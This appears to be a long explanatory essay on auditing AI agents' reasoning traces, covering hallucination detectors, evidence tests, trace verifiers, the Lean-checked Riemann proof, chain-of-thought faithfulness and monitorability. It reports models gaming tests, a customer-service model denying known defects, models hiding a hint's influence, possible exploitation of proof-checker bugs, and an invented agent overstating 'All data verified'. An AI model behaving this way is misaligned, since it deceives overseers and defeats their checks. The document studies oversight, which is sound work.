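A detector that reads a whole trace may get most of its information from the last line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, while REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. In both tests, each trace keeps its original label, "correct" or "incorrect". A detector that judges the reasoning should still be able to tell the two groups apart.

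They tested eight detectors on traces from five models and four sets of problems. Some of the low scores follow from the design, since a detector that only compares final answers must score 50% under FORCE, where all the answers are the same. The results for RACE are more informative, because it is meant to judge the reasoning as well. On difficult science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 24% under FORCE, which means it usually ranked the traces the wrong way round, and 59% under REMOVE. The reasoning was the same in both tests, so the difference must have come from how the answer appeared.

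Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, which ignores the steps that announce the answer. It looks for signs of unsettled reasoning, such as growing use of words like "perhaps", irregular step lengths, and samples that use different vocabulary. In most cases its scores barely changed between the two tests, as expected from its design, but they ranged from about 45% to 84%. A well-written but invalid argument could also show none of the signs TRACT looks for.

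The labels also limit what the tests can show. In the algebra example, the trace reaches 10 but the model answers 8, so the trace is labeled "incorrect" although its reasoning is right. FORCE would replace the 8 with 10 but keep the label, so a detector that correctly approved the reasoning would score lower. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. An auditor has good reason to distrust a detector that fails them, but passing does not show that a detector checks logic.

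### Whether the evidence justifies the confidence

Karim and colleagues propose a test for single claims. It asks whether the evidence an agent cites is strong enough for the confidence it states:

1. The model writes each claim with the passages it relies on and a confidence, *o*.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the full record and estimates the probability that the claim follows from it, *p₁*.
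3. A program blanks out the cited passages but leaves everything else in place.
4. The verifier estimates the probability again, *p₀*.

The test then compares two quantities, measured in bits:

- **needed** = D(*o* ‖ *p₀*)
- **supplied** = D(*p₁* ‖ *p₀*)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another:

D(q ‖ p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

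If the evidence supplies fewer bits than the claim needs, the claim is "under-budget".

In the migration, the agent found mismatched checksums at 11:40 and concluded that customers had changed records during copying. Suppose it states this with a confidence of 0.95 and cites log entry 57, which shows the mismatch. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.5 with that entry blanked out and only 0.7 with it restored, because a faulty copy command could also have caused the mismatch.

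- needed: 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5) = 0.71 bits
- supplied: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.12 bits

The entry provides about a sixth of the evidence the claim requires. The agent should lower its confidence to 0.7 or find better evidence, such as a record of customers' changes on the old server.

The formula does not distinguish evidence that raises the probability from evidence that lowers it. If log entry 57 had reduced the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, it would also have supplied 0.71 bits, and the claim would have passed despite the evidence against it. The auditor must therefore check that *p₁* is higher than *p₀*. When *p₁* and *o* are both above *p₀*, the test is equivalent to checking that *p₁* is at least as high as *o*, so a claim can pass on evidence that contributes almost nothing. With *p₀* at 0.94, *p₁* at 0.96 and *o* at 0.95, the cited passage supplies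 only 0.006 bits, but the claim needs even less. When a passage supplies so little, the agent's real grounds for the claim, if it has any, must lie elsewhere.

Karim and colleagues tried the method with a fixed target of 0.75 in place of the stated confidence. On artificial tasks that required Mistral-7B to recall a value from far back in a text, 99.5% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 63.7% of those that failed. On a reading test, 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that passed were correct, compared with 62% of those that failed. But about four-fifths of its answers failed, so the method flagged many correct answers.

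The result also depends on the verifier's own probabilities, which may be badly calibrated. As Karim and colleagues acknowledge, a claim can pass even if the model reached it in some other way and cited suitable evidence afterwards.

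## Checking whether the recorded steps are sound

A test of whether the evidence supports a claim takes the claims one at a time. An auditor also has to check the steps between them, because an agent can draw a bad conclusion from a well-supported claim. In the migration, the agent might write: "Both price lists have 48,210 rows, so the new one is identical to the old one." Checking that sentence involves three tasks:

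1. **Identify the premises.** The agent states one, that the row counts are equal. It also relies on an unstated one, that tables with equal row counts hold the same data.
2. **Test the inference.** The auditor asks whether the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. With only the stated premise it would not, because one price could differ. With both premises it would.
3. **Test the premises.** The auditor can look up the row counts in the action log or count again. The unstated premise is false.

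An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An auditor can make any faulty inference valid by adding a premise that links the evidence to the conclusion, but the fault then lies in the added premise, and a checker that tests only inferences would miss it. The checker also needs a record of which earlier steps each new step uses, because a valid step can rely on a false result from 50 steps earlier.

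### How VeryTrace makes a trace checkable

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work by translating the trace into a form that a program can read. One model reads the task without the trace and lists the initial facts, the assumptions and the constraints. Some constraints must hold at every step and others only at the end. A second model then rewrites the trace as numbered steps, each with its premises. The researchers separated the two jobs because a model that had read the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace breaks.

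There are four types of step. The examples apply them to the migration.

| Step | Example | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | The website may be offline for at most ten minutes | A model judges whether this is consistent with the task |
| Compute | Time offline = 4 + 3 = 7 minutes | A program repeats the calculation |
| Deduce | Matching checksums mean matching data, and the checksums match, so the data match | A model judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises by the stated rule |
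| Conclude | The website can switch to the new server | A model judges whether this follows from the earlier claims, which it takes as true |

A program also checks that every premise comes from the task or an earlier step. If a constraint is written as a formula, such as "time offline ≤ 10", the program tests it after every step. A model judges constraints stated only in words. When a check fails, the system reports the step and the fault, and the original model tries again, up to five times.

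A weakness in the second model's instructions is that it must add any assumptions in the trace to the list taken from the task. If the migration trace included the assumption that nobody writes to the database during the copying, the model would add it to the list, and the later consistency check could pass it because it was listed.

How much a program can check depends on the subject. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, programs handled 81% of the checks on computation steps in competition mathematics and 62% to 71% in a robot-planning task. In questions about family relationships, they handled under 3%, so nearly every verdict came from a model.

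### What VeryTrace's results measure

In the planning task, the model had to guide a robot across a grid to a target while avoiding obstacles. The test had 100 tasks for each of three grid sizes, and larger grids needed longer plans. The Qwen model solved 60% of the tasks unaided, 70% when it wrote and answered its own verification questions, and 89% with VeryTrace.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which a model replaced the programs that check calculations and constraints.

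| Test | Success with programs and models (%) | Success with models only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, small grid | 98 | 99 |
| Planning, medium grid | 91 | 84 |
| Planning, large grid | 82 | 77 |
| Competition mathematics | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Family relationships | 69.4 | 67.9 |

In both versions, success fell as plans got longer. The programs appear to have helped most on the medium and large grids, but with 100 tasks per size, the differences could be due to chance. The gap in mathematics was two problems out of 30. Even without the programs, the system solved 87% of the planning tasks, so most of the improvement over the unaided model came from the translation, the models' checks and the extra attempts.

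These figures count right final answers after repairs, so they do not show how often the verifier judged the reasoning correctly. Zhong and colleagues tested that separately on solutions to school arithmetic problems. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. The record of a migration would be much longer, and each additional step would add to the work of checking and give the verifier another chance to make a mistake.

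Another difficulty is that the programs check only the translation, not the original trace. If the translator corrects a bad inference, the programs can't catch the mistake. The researchers had a model rate the translations for accuracy from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 when the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.6 when it didn't, so the rating would give an auditor almost no warning of a wrong verdict.

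### Auditing beliefs before the agent acts

VeryTrace checks a finished trace, but an agent about to delete a database needs the check before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a system that aims to provide this earlier check. It looks for six types of violation, shown here with examples from the migration.

| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing assumption | The agent relies on nobody changing a record during the copying but never says so |
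| Invalid precondition | It decides to switch the website although a table has failed verification |
| Unjustified inference | It concludes from equal row counts that the data match |
| Circular reasoning | It dismisses missing rows as duplicates because the copy is complete, then calls the copy complete because only duplicates are missing |
| Contradiction | It says that the website stayed online throughout and that it paused the website at 11:45 |
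| Overgeneralisation | It concludes from one matching table that all tables match |

Yuan and colleagues test whether the available evidence supports each step. They call this property "faithfulness", but it is closer to soundness.

SAVER first has the same model answer in four styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. It picks two answers whose reasoning differs in structure, because similar answers may share a hidden mistake. A second use of a language model, as auditor, goes through the steps and lists each violation and what would count as fixing it. The model then edits only the faulty part. The cycle repeats until the auditor finds no more violations, up to a limit of ten rounds.

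In one example, the question is how many people an arena seats. One answer estimates 3,500 to 4,000 based on similar arenas and settles on 3,700. The auditor flags this as an unjustified inference, and the repaired answer gives the exact number from a cited source.

The main tests used questions that require facts from several documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one such collection, HotpotQA:

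| Method | Violations per trace | Traces with no violation found | Answers exactly matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 1.98 | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 1.33 | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repair | 1.56 | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 0.37 | 81.4% | 43.7% |

Repairing the traces more than doubled the share that appeared free of faults, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The answers may not have depended on the faulty steps, or many of the faults may have been minor. Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed the change in the traces.

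The improvement in the traces is also less certain than it looks, because the same auditing procedure guided SAVER's repairs and scored the traces. SAVER had revised its traces until that procedure found no more problems or the limit on rounds was reached, and the other methods had not. Having people judge the traces would be a fairer test.

A clean trace did not guarantee a right answer either. The traces had no detected violation in 81.4% of cases, but only 43.7% of the answers matched, so at least 37% of the questions had a clean trace and an answer that did not match. Some of those answers were probably right but worded differently. All six collections in the study consist of questions to answer or claims to verify, so it remains unknown how well SAVER would prevent a harmful action.

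### How often right answers come with invalid traces

Both systems rely on models to judge at least some steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using problems for which a program can determine what every step should contain. The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics questions.

In one iGSM problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees is three more than that, 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, so the total is 21 × 39. To keep the numbers small, iGSM replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and the final answer is 14.

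A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- it defines every name before using it
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires
- the arithmetic is correct
- it ends with the quantity the question asked for.

The program separately compares the answer with the true one. The second check covers a number's source as well as its value. There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so a trace that added the manatees to the ilea instead of the salivary glands would get the right total but fail this check.

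The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces without unnecessary steps, using problems that needed at most 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level, including problems harder than those in training.

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
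| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The share of right answers with invalid traces, shown in the last column, is fairly stable. Accuracy on the hardest problems differed by ten percentage points between two training runs, but about 32% of the right answers had invalid traces in both. Training for twice as long reduced this share only to 29%.

On the hardest problems, 750 right answers had an invalid trace. Just under half of these traces had a fault visible in the trace itself, usually an undefined symbol or something else the program could not parse. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 looked correct on their own, and the program found the fault only by comparing them with the problem. Nearly all used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 cases the mistake did not change the step's value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the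 error.

VeryTrace could miss the same kind of fault. When its program repeats a calculation, it confirms that 21 + 18 is 39 but not that 21 was the right number to use. An auditor of the migration would likewise need to check that each checksum came from the table the agent named, because comparing the old customer table with itself would also produce a perfect match.

The 31.6% figure isn't an estimate for other tasks. This task has only 23 possible values, and zeros spread through multiplication, so mistakes often cancel out by luck. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But many of an agent's conclusions, such as "the copy is intact", can only be true or false, so an agent can also easily be right for a bad reason.

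Some traces that the program counted as valid also ended in wrong answers. At 23 operations, this happened with 109 of the 1,735 valid traces, or 6%. In an easier problem, the model used the right six numbers but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The program passed the trace because it doesn't check how a step combines its numbers. A valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so a program that also checked this would have rejected the trace. An auditor therefore can't assume that an answer is right because its trace passed an incomplete set of checks, or that a trace is valid because its answer is right.

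### What the model gains from its trace

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged traces. For one model, they scrambled the words and symbols in the first 30% of each trace's sentences. That model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. The scrambled text evidently helped the model, though nobody could have followed it as an argument.

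Another model was trained on traces from unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of questions within the training range, mostly short ones, though the traces it wrote were unrelated to the questions. The model without traces scored 88%, so the unrelated traces did not help.

A concise trace is also weak evidence of planning, because the model may have learned to leave out unnecessary steps by imitating its training traces. The traces used to train iGSM models had no unnecessary steps, and earlier researchers took the models' shortest-possible solutions as a sign that they worked out in advance which quantities they needed. When a model was trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, down from 99.9%. Changing the question but not the rest of the problem also made the model trained on concise traces more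 likely to include unnecessary steps, most of which belonged to the solution of the original question.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to leading models, which are much larger and trained on ordinary text. They also point out that an invalid trace does not prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. Still, the validity of their model's traces declined on problems harder than those in its training, even though it had learned from perfect examples and had no incentive to hide anything.

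### When a proof replaces the trace

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes ignore the trace completely. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line. The finished proof is therefore a certificate that anyone can check without trusting its author or knowing how the author found it.

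The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove it and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no paper for people to read because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

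No auditor could have read that as a reasoning trace. Yet within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
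3. Two tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accepted the file.

None of these checks required a record of the months that Alpöge had spent working with Claude.

The fourth check used several programs because a proof checker can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a number of them in Lean and similar systems in 2026. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any agent do this unless asked to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

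### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes the theorem in two lines of Lean that look right but allow zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

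Lean accepts those lines as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof. A true statement of the wrong theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it and only a careful reader would notice the mistake.

Formal code can also prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena looks at 290 theorems with such code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

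The amount a person must read varies greatly. For the Riemann release, it is a little over twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains clause by clause. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions. In two of the lines that state this hypothesis, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would make the statement false. For another recent machine-checked result, the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

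A certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* outlines the argument in 14 components, but mathematicians will need much longer to follow the whole proof than it took to check it.

### Why a migration plan has no such certificate

A proof checker could certify part of the migration. A developer might prove, for example, that the script never reaches the deletion command unless the comparison has returned "equal" and the approval field contains "yes". Such a proof would be useful because it covers every possible run of the script.

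But the proof would depend on factual premises that it could not establish, such as that the script is connected to the right server, that a manager really gave the approval, and that customers made no changes after the comparison. An auditor has to find evidence for each of these, and the evidence can be wrong or go out of date within minutes. Much of an agent's reasoning is also only probable. When the agent infers from a mismatch that customers changed some records, it is choosing the most likely explanation, which a proof checker would correctly reject as a deduction.

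The goal is also hard to define formally. A definition of "all customer data intact" would have to specify whether closed accounts count and whether a changed date format is damage. The company might not discover what it meant until it saw a case the definition got wrong.

For the migration, the closest equivalent to a certificate is a full comparison of the two databases while the website is paused. Anyone with access could repeat the comparison without reading the agent's reasoning, but only until the agent deletes the original database.

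## Whether the trace reports the reasoning that produced the answer

A proof checker can't verify the migration, so an auditor who wants to know why the agent deleted the original database has to rely on the agent's reasoning trace. Even a sound trace may omit what led to the decision, such as the five o'clock deadline. Researchers look for such omissions by changing the prompt, the trace or the model and seeing how the answer changes, if at all.

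### Planting a hint

In the simplest test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. C is wrong, and the model did not choose it the first time. If the model now chooses C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the professor. If the trace gives only other reasons for C, it has left out something that probably influenced the answer.

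The main methods date from 2023. *CASE* (2026) sorts them by what the researcher changes. Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Lanham and colleagues changed the trace in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Both studies used models that predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found omissions in the traces of these newer models too.

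A trace that doesn't mention the hint is hard to interpret. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write down real points in favour of C and choose C because of them. The trace would then be incomplete, but the reasons in it would have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) concedes that a model could get a perfect score on the paper's own measure by calling every feature of a question influential.

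### Cutting or replacing the trace

Another group of tests asks whether the answer depends on the trace. In "early answering", the researcher cuts the trace off at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. The score is the area over a curve that shows how likely the model is to keep its original answer at each point. With evenly spaced cuts, this is roughly:

score = 1 − average probability of keeping the answer

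Suppose the migration agent decided to delete the original, and a researcher cuts its trace at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. If the probabilities of the same decision at those points are 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00, the score is 0.03, and the agent had almost decided before it wrote anything. If they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.5, and the agent mostly reached the decision while writing.

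A trace with a low score may still be accurate, because the model may have worked out the same argument internally before writing it down. A high score is also possible when the written argument did not produce the answer, since the model may only need the extra computation that a longer text allows. The "filler tokens" test checks for this by replacing the trace with meaningless text of a similar length. If the model still reaches its answer, it did not need the content of the trace.

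*CASE* also uses two tests to separate the trace's influence on the answer from the question's direct influence. The first replaces the trace with one that supports a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The second keeps the trace fixed and changes the question. If the answer changes anyway, the model is using something from the question that bypasses the trace. In the migration, a researcher could keep the argument about checksums, remove the five o'clock deadline and see whether the agent still issues the deletion command.

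Researchers can also change the model itself, for example by altering the knowledge in its parameters that a step relies on.

All these tests are indirect, because nobody has a record of a large model's actual reasoning to compare with its trace. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is therefore no gold standard for faithfulness. Human judges cannot supply one, because they can only tell whether a trace is plausible. *CASE* reports that Zaman and Srivastava compared the existing measures in 2025 and found early answering and filler tokens among the most reliable. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures together, because training that improves one does not always improve the others.

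### Four levels of access and four properties

Even a good faithfulness test would not show whether an auditor can use the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the other. They first divide what the auditor can see into four levels.

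| Level | What the auditor sees | What this might be in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The model's activations and how they affect one another | Its hidden states as it chose the deletion command |
| II. Raw trace | Everything the model wrote before answering or acting | "Row counts match. Checksums would be safer, but time is short." |
| III. Processed trace | A summary or filtered version from the developer | "The agent verified the copy." |
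| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in the final message | "Migration complete. All data verified." |

Each level can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the doubts and changes of mind that an auditor needs to judge confidence, and make the reasoning look more orderly than it was. In the invented example, the admission about time disappears between levels II and III.

Li and colleagues then distinguish four properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

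| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can anyone see the reasoning? | Access to a trace |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | The activations represent what a step says, and this affects the answer |
| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given property? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases |
| Localisability | Does a small part of the model control the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |

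Two case studies test whether these properties come apart. Both centre on DeepSeek-14B, an open model whose activations the researchers could inspect.

### A jury that had the reference answer

In the first case, the model analysed 200 pieces of code to decide whether each contained a security flaw, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Li and colleagues fed the model's reasoning back into it and trained probes on its activations to detect which steps the text contained, such as identifying a flaw. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But the model was reading the text that contained those steps, and a classifier given only the words did about as well. The results therefore show that the model represented what it read, not that the steps had produced its answer.

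To test for a causal effect, the researchers suppressed the direction in the model's activations that the probe associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a flaw in its reasoning, it no longer did. This suggests the direction affects the answer, but only weakly. The results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases.

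A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. Each model saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and the jury voted to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched a human expert's in 42% of the 59 test cases, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%.

The expert judged 34 analyses from DeepSeek-14B and two larger models incorrect, but the jury recognised only 4 of them as incorrect. One analysis that the jury accepted concerned a program that reserves space for two copies of a piece of text. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character (a marker for the end of text), so the copies fit even if a null character appears in the middle. DeepSeek-14B wrongly concluded that a null character there would make the program reserve too little space, so that the copies overflowed.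 Two human reviewers rejected this conclusion.

The jury's task was not impossible, since a second expert who saw the same material agreed moderately with the first (kappa 0.56), whereas the jury's kappa with either was about 0.15. The jury's 42% probably understates how well it would do on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a high share of cases that a monitor had judged wrongly. When the jury only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, it scored 66% against 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. A jury with models from three companies scored 71% on this task, but one member gave usable votes in only 15 of the cases.

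The case shows only that this jury was unreliable even though it had a visible trace, the reference answer and some evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. If the company's monitor approved a bad argument in the migration trace, making the trace more faithful would not help.

### A monitor that succeeded without the trace

In the second case, Li and colleagues used the hint test. They put 398 questions to DeepSeek-14B, with and without a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the hint, the model gave the professor's answer to 112 questions. It had answered 48 of these correctly without the hint, so the hint plausibly caused those mistakes. For example, when asked about Pope Urban II's interest in Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimage without the hint, but chose trade routes when told that the professor favoured that answer.

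GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It was given the question, the trace, the final answer and the answer key for 22 cases, and it correctly classified all of them, including the 11 in which the hint had changed the answer. This does not show that reading the trace helped, because comparing the final answer with the answer key would also have classified all 22 correctly. The monitored model had given the professor's answer in all 11 changed cases and the correct answer in the other 11.

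The researchers also tried to find where in the model the hint took effect. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. If a certain place in the model carries the hint's influence, patching it should restore the original answer. They measured this as:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the professor's. If *m* is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then R = 3/6, so the patch has undone half of the hint's effect. Patching a place that carried the hint's influence should give a higher R when the hint changed the answer than when it did not.

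In seven tests, only a broad search found such places, and the difference disappeared when the researchers tested those places separately. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it. Neither would show that the traces are unfaithful.

An auditor cannot settle the question by reading the traces either. In the selected set, 30 traces could be classified, and 22 of them (73%) mentioned the professor. The hint had not changed the answer in 21 of the 30 cases, so an auditor who took a mention of the professor as a sign that it had would have been wrong at least 13 times.

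### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should attach a "licensing statement". It lists the property claimed, the evidence the researchers examined, their level of access, and every link between the evidence and the conclusion. Each link is either tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed.

They illustrate this with a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers to false authority. Based on the professor experiment, the links would be:

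| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to the trace | Tested, unsupported | Most traces mention the professor, but no test tied this to the computation |
| From the trace to the answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the traces to see whether the answers changed |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor | Tested, supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases, against 50% for guessing |

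A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported. It is conditionally licensed if some links are assumed and none is unsupported. Otherwise, it is not licensed. The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. For now, it may also treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning, but only until someone tests that link. It may not tell students that a trace shows how the assistant reached its answer.

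It is easy to take the labels to show more than they do. The monitor in this example had the answer key, which a university has for its own exercises but not for every question a student might ask. "Unsupported" can also mean either that a test went against the claim or that it was inconclusive. The statement is useful mainly because the author must write such conditions next to the conclusion.

For the migration, the statement would separate when the agent deleted the original from why. The action log is enough to show that the agent deleted it after the checksums matched. Showing that the agent deleted it because they matched also requires evidence of the links from model to trace and from trace to action. The company could test these links on a copy by making the checksums differ and seeing whether the agent still tries to delete.

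Better monitors would change some of these results. Li and colleagues mention GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after they submitted the paper, but argue that a better monitor improves monitorability and shows nothing about faithfulness. A monitor that outperformed people would also be harder to test, because agreement with people would no longer prove it right. To check its judgment about a security flaw, researchers would have to run the attack and see whether it worked.

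### What an incomplete trace can still show

An incomplete account can still be useful to an auditor. If the agent writes "I will skip the checksums because time is short", and the log contains no checksums, the company has learned something important whether or not time was the only reason.

This is the main argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, AISI and several universities and research groups. The paper accepts that traces are incomplete and recommends monitoring them alongside other safety methods. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or followed malicious instructions from a website have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so. Traces have also exposed faulty tests, for example by showing that a model had memorised the answers.

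Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its trace. The first is that hard tasks require it. Most leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed series of layers. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. The second reason is that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to.

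The first reason is stronger, but it applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing. Deciding to delete a database may need too little reasoning to be one of them. Even for hard tasks, the first reason means only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. People may be unable to understand that part, or the part that matters may be elsewhere. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* found such failures in its experiments and could not yet explain them. They cannot all come from a model deciding first and inventing reasons later, because the model could not do these tasks without its trace.

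Auditors can treat a trace that reveals a fault as good evidence of that fault. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace with no sign of trouble is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

How much a trace reveals also depends on who reads it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) measures "causal recall", the share of cases a monitor detects among those where a planted influence changed the outcome. In the professor experiment, this would count only answers that the professor had changed, so a monitor would gain nothing by flagging other traces that mention a professor. A monitor that flags everything would still score 100%, so false alarms need a separate count.

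### Rewarding traces for being informative

If useful traces are partly a matter of habit, training might strengthen the habit. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. The model produces several traces and outputs for the same task, and each trace earns:

reward = (1 / length of output) × log [P(output given its own trace) / average P(output given each trace)]

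Suppose a model writes four traces about the migration. The output "do not delete yet" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace, which records a checksum mismatch, and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1. If the trace had contained only "I should be careful", and the output had been equally likely after all four traces, the reward would have been log 1, or zero.

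The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in the output that follows a given trace, so that the words in the trace keep their ordinary meaning. It uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular reader.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. One was a small coding model that often passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Another was a customer-service model that denied known product defects. A separate monitor read only their traces. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions rewarded simply for writing longer traces.

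| Model and training | Runs with the bad behaviour | Share of those runs the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Coding, informative traces | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Coding, longer traces | 64.4% | 3.9% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer service, informative traces | 24.5% | 93.1% |
| Customer service, longer traces | 15.8% | 38.8% |

The monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining failures, but it raised false alarms on only 3.9% of the other runs. The low figure for bad behaviour in the last row is misleading because that model refused to answer in about two-thirds of runs.

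Longer traces did help in another experiment. The researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered a language model's ratings of their coverage and legibility, the two qualities that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes to measure. Coverage means that the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and legibility means that a person can follow it. Ratings of these qualities do not measure faithfulness. On difficult science questions, training for informative traces recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but training for longer traces did about as well.

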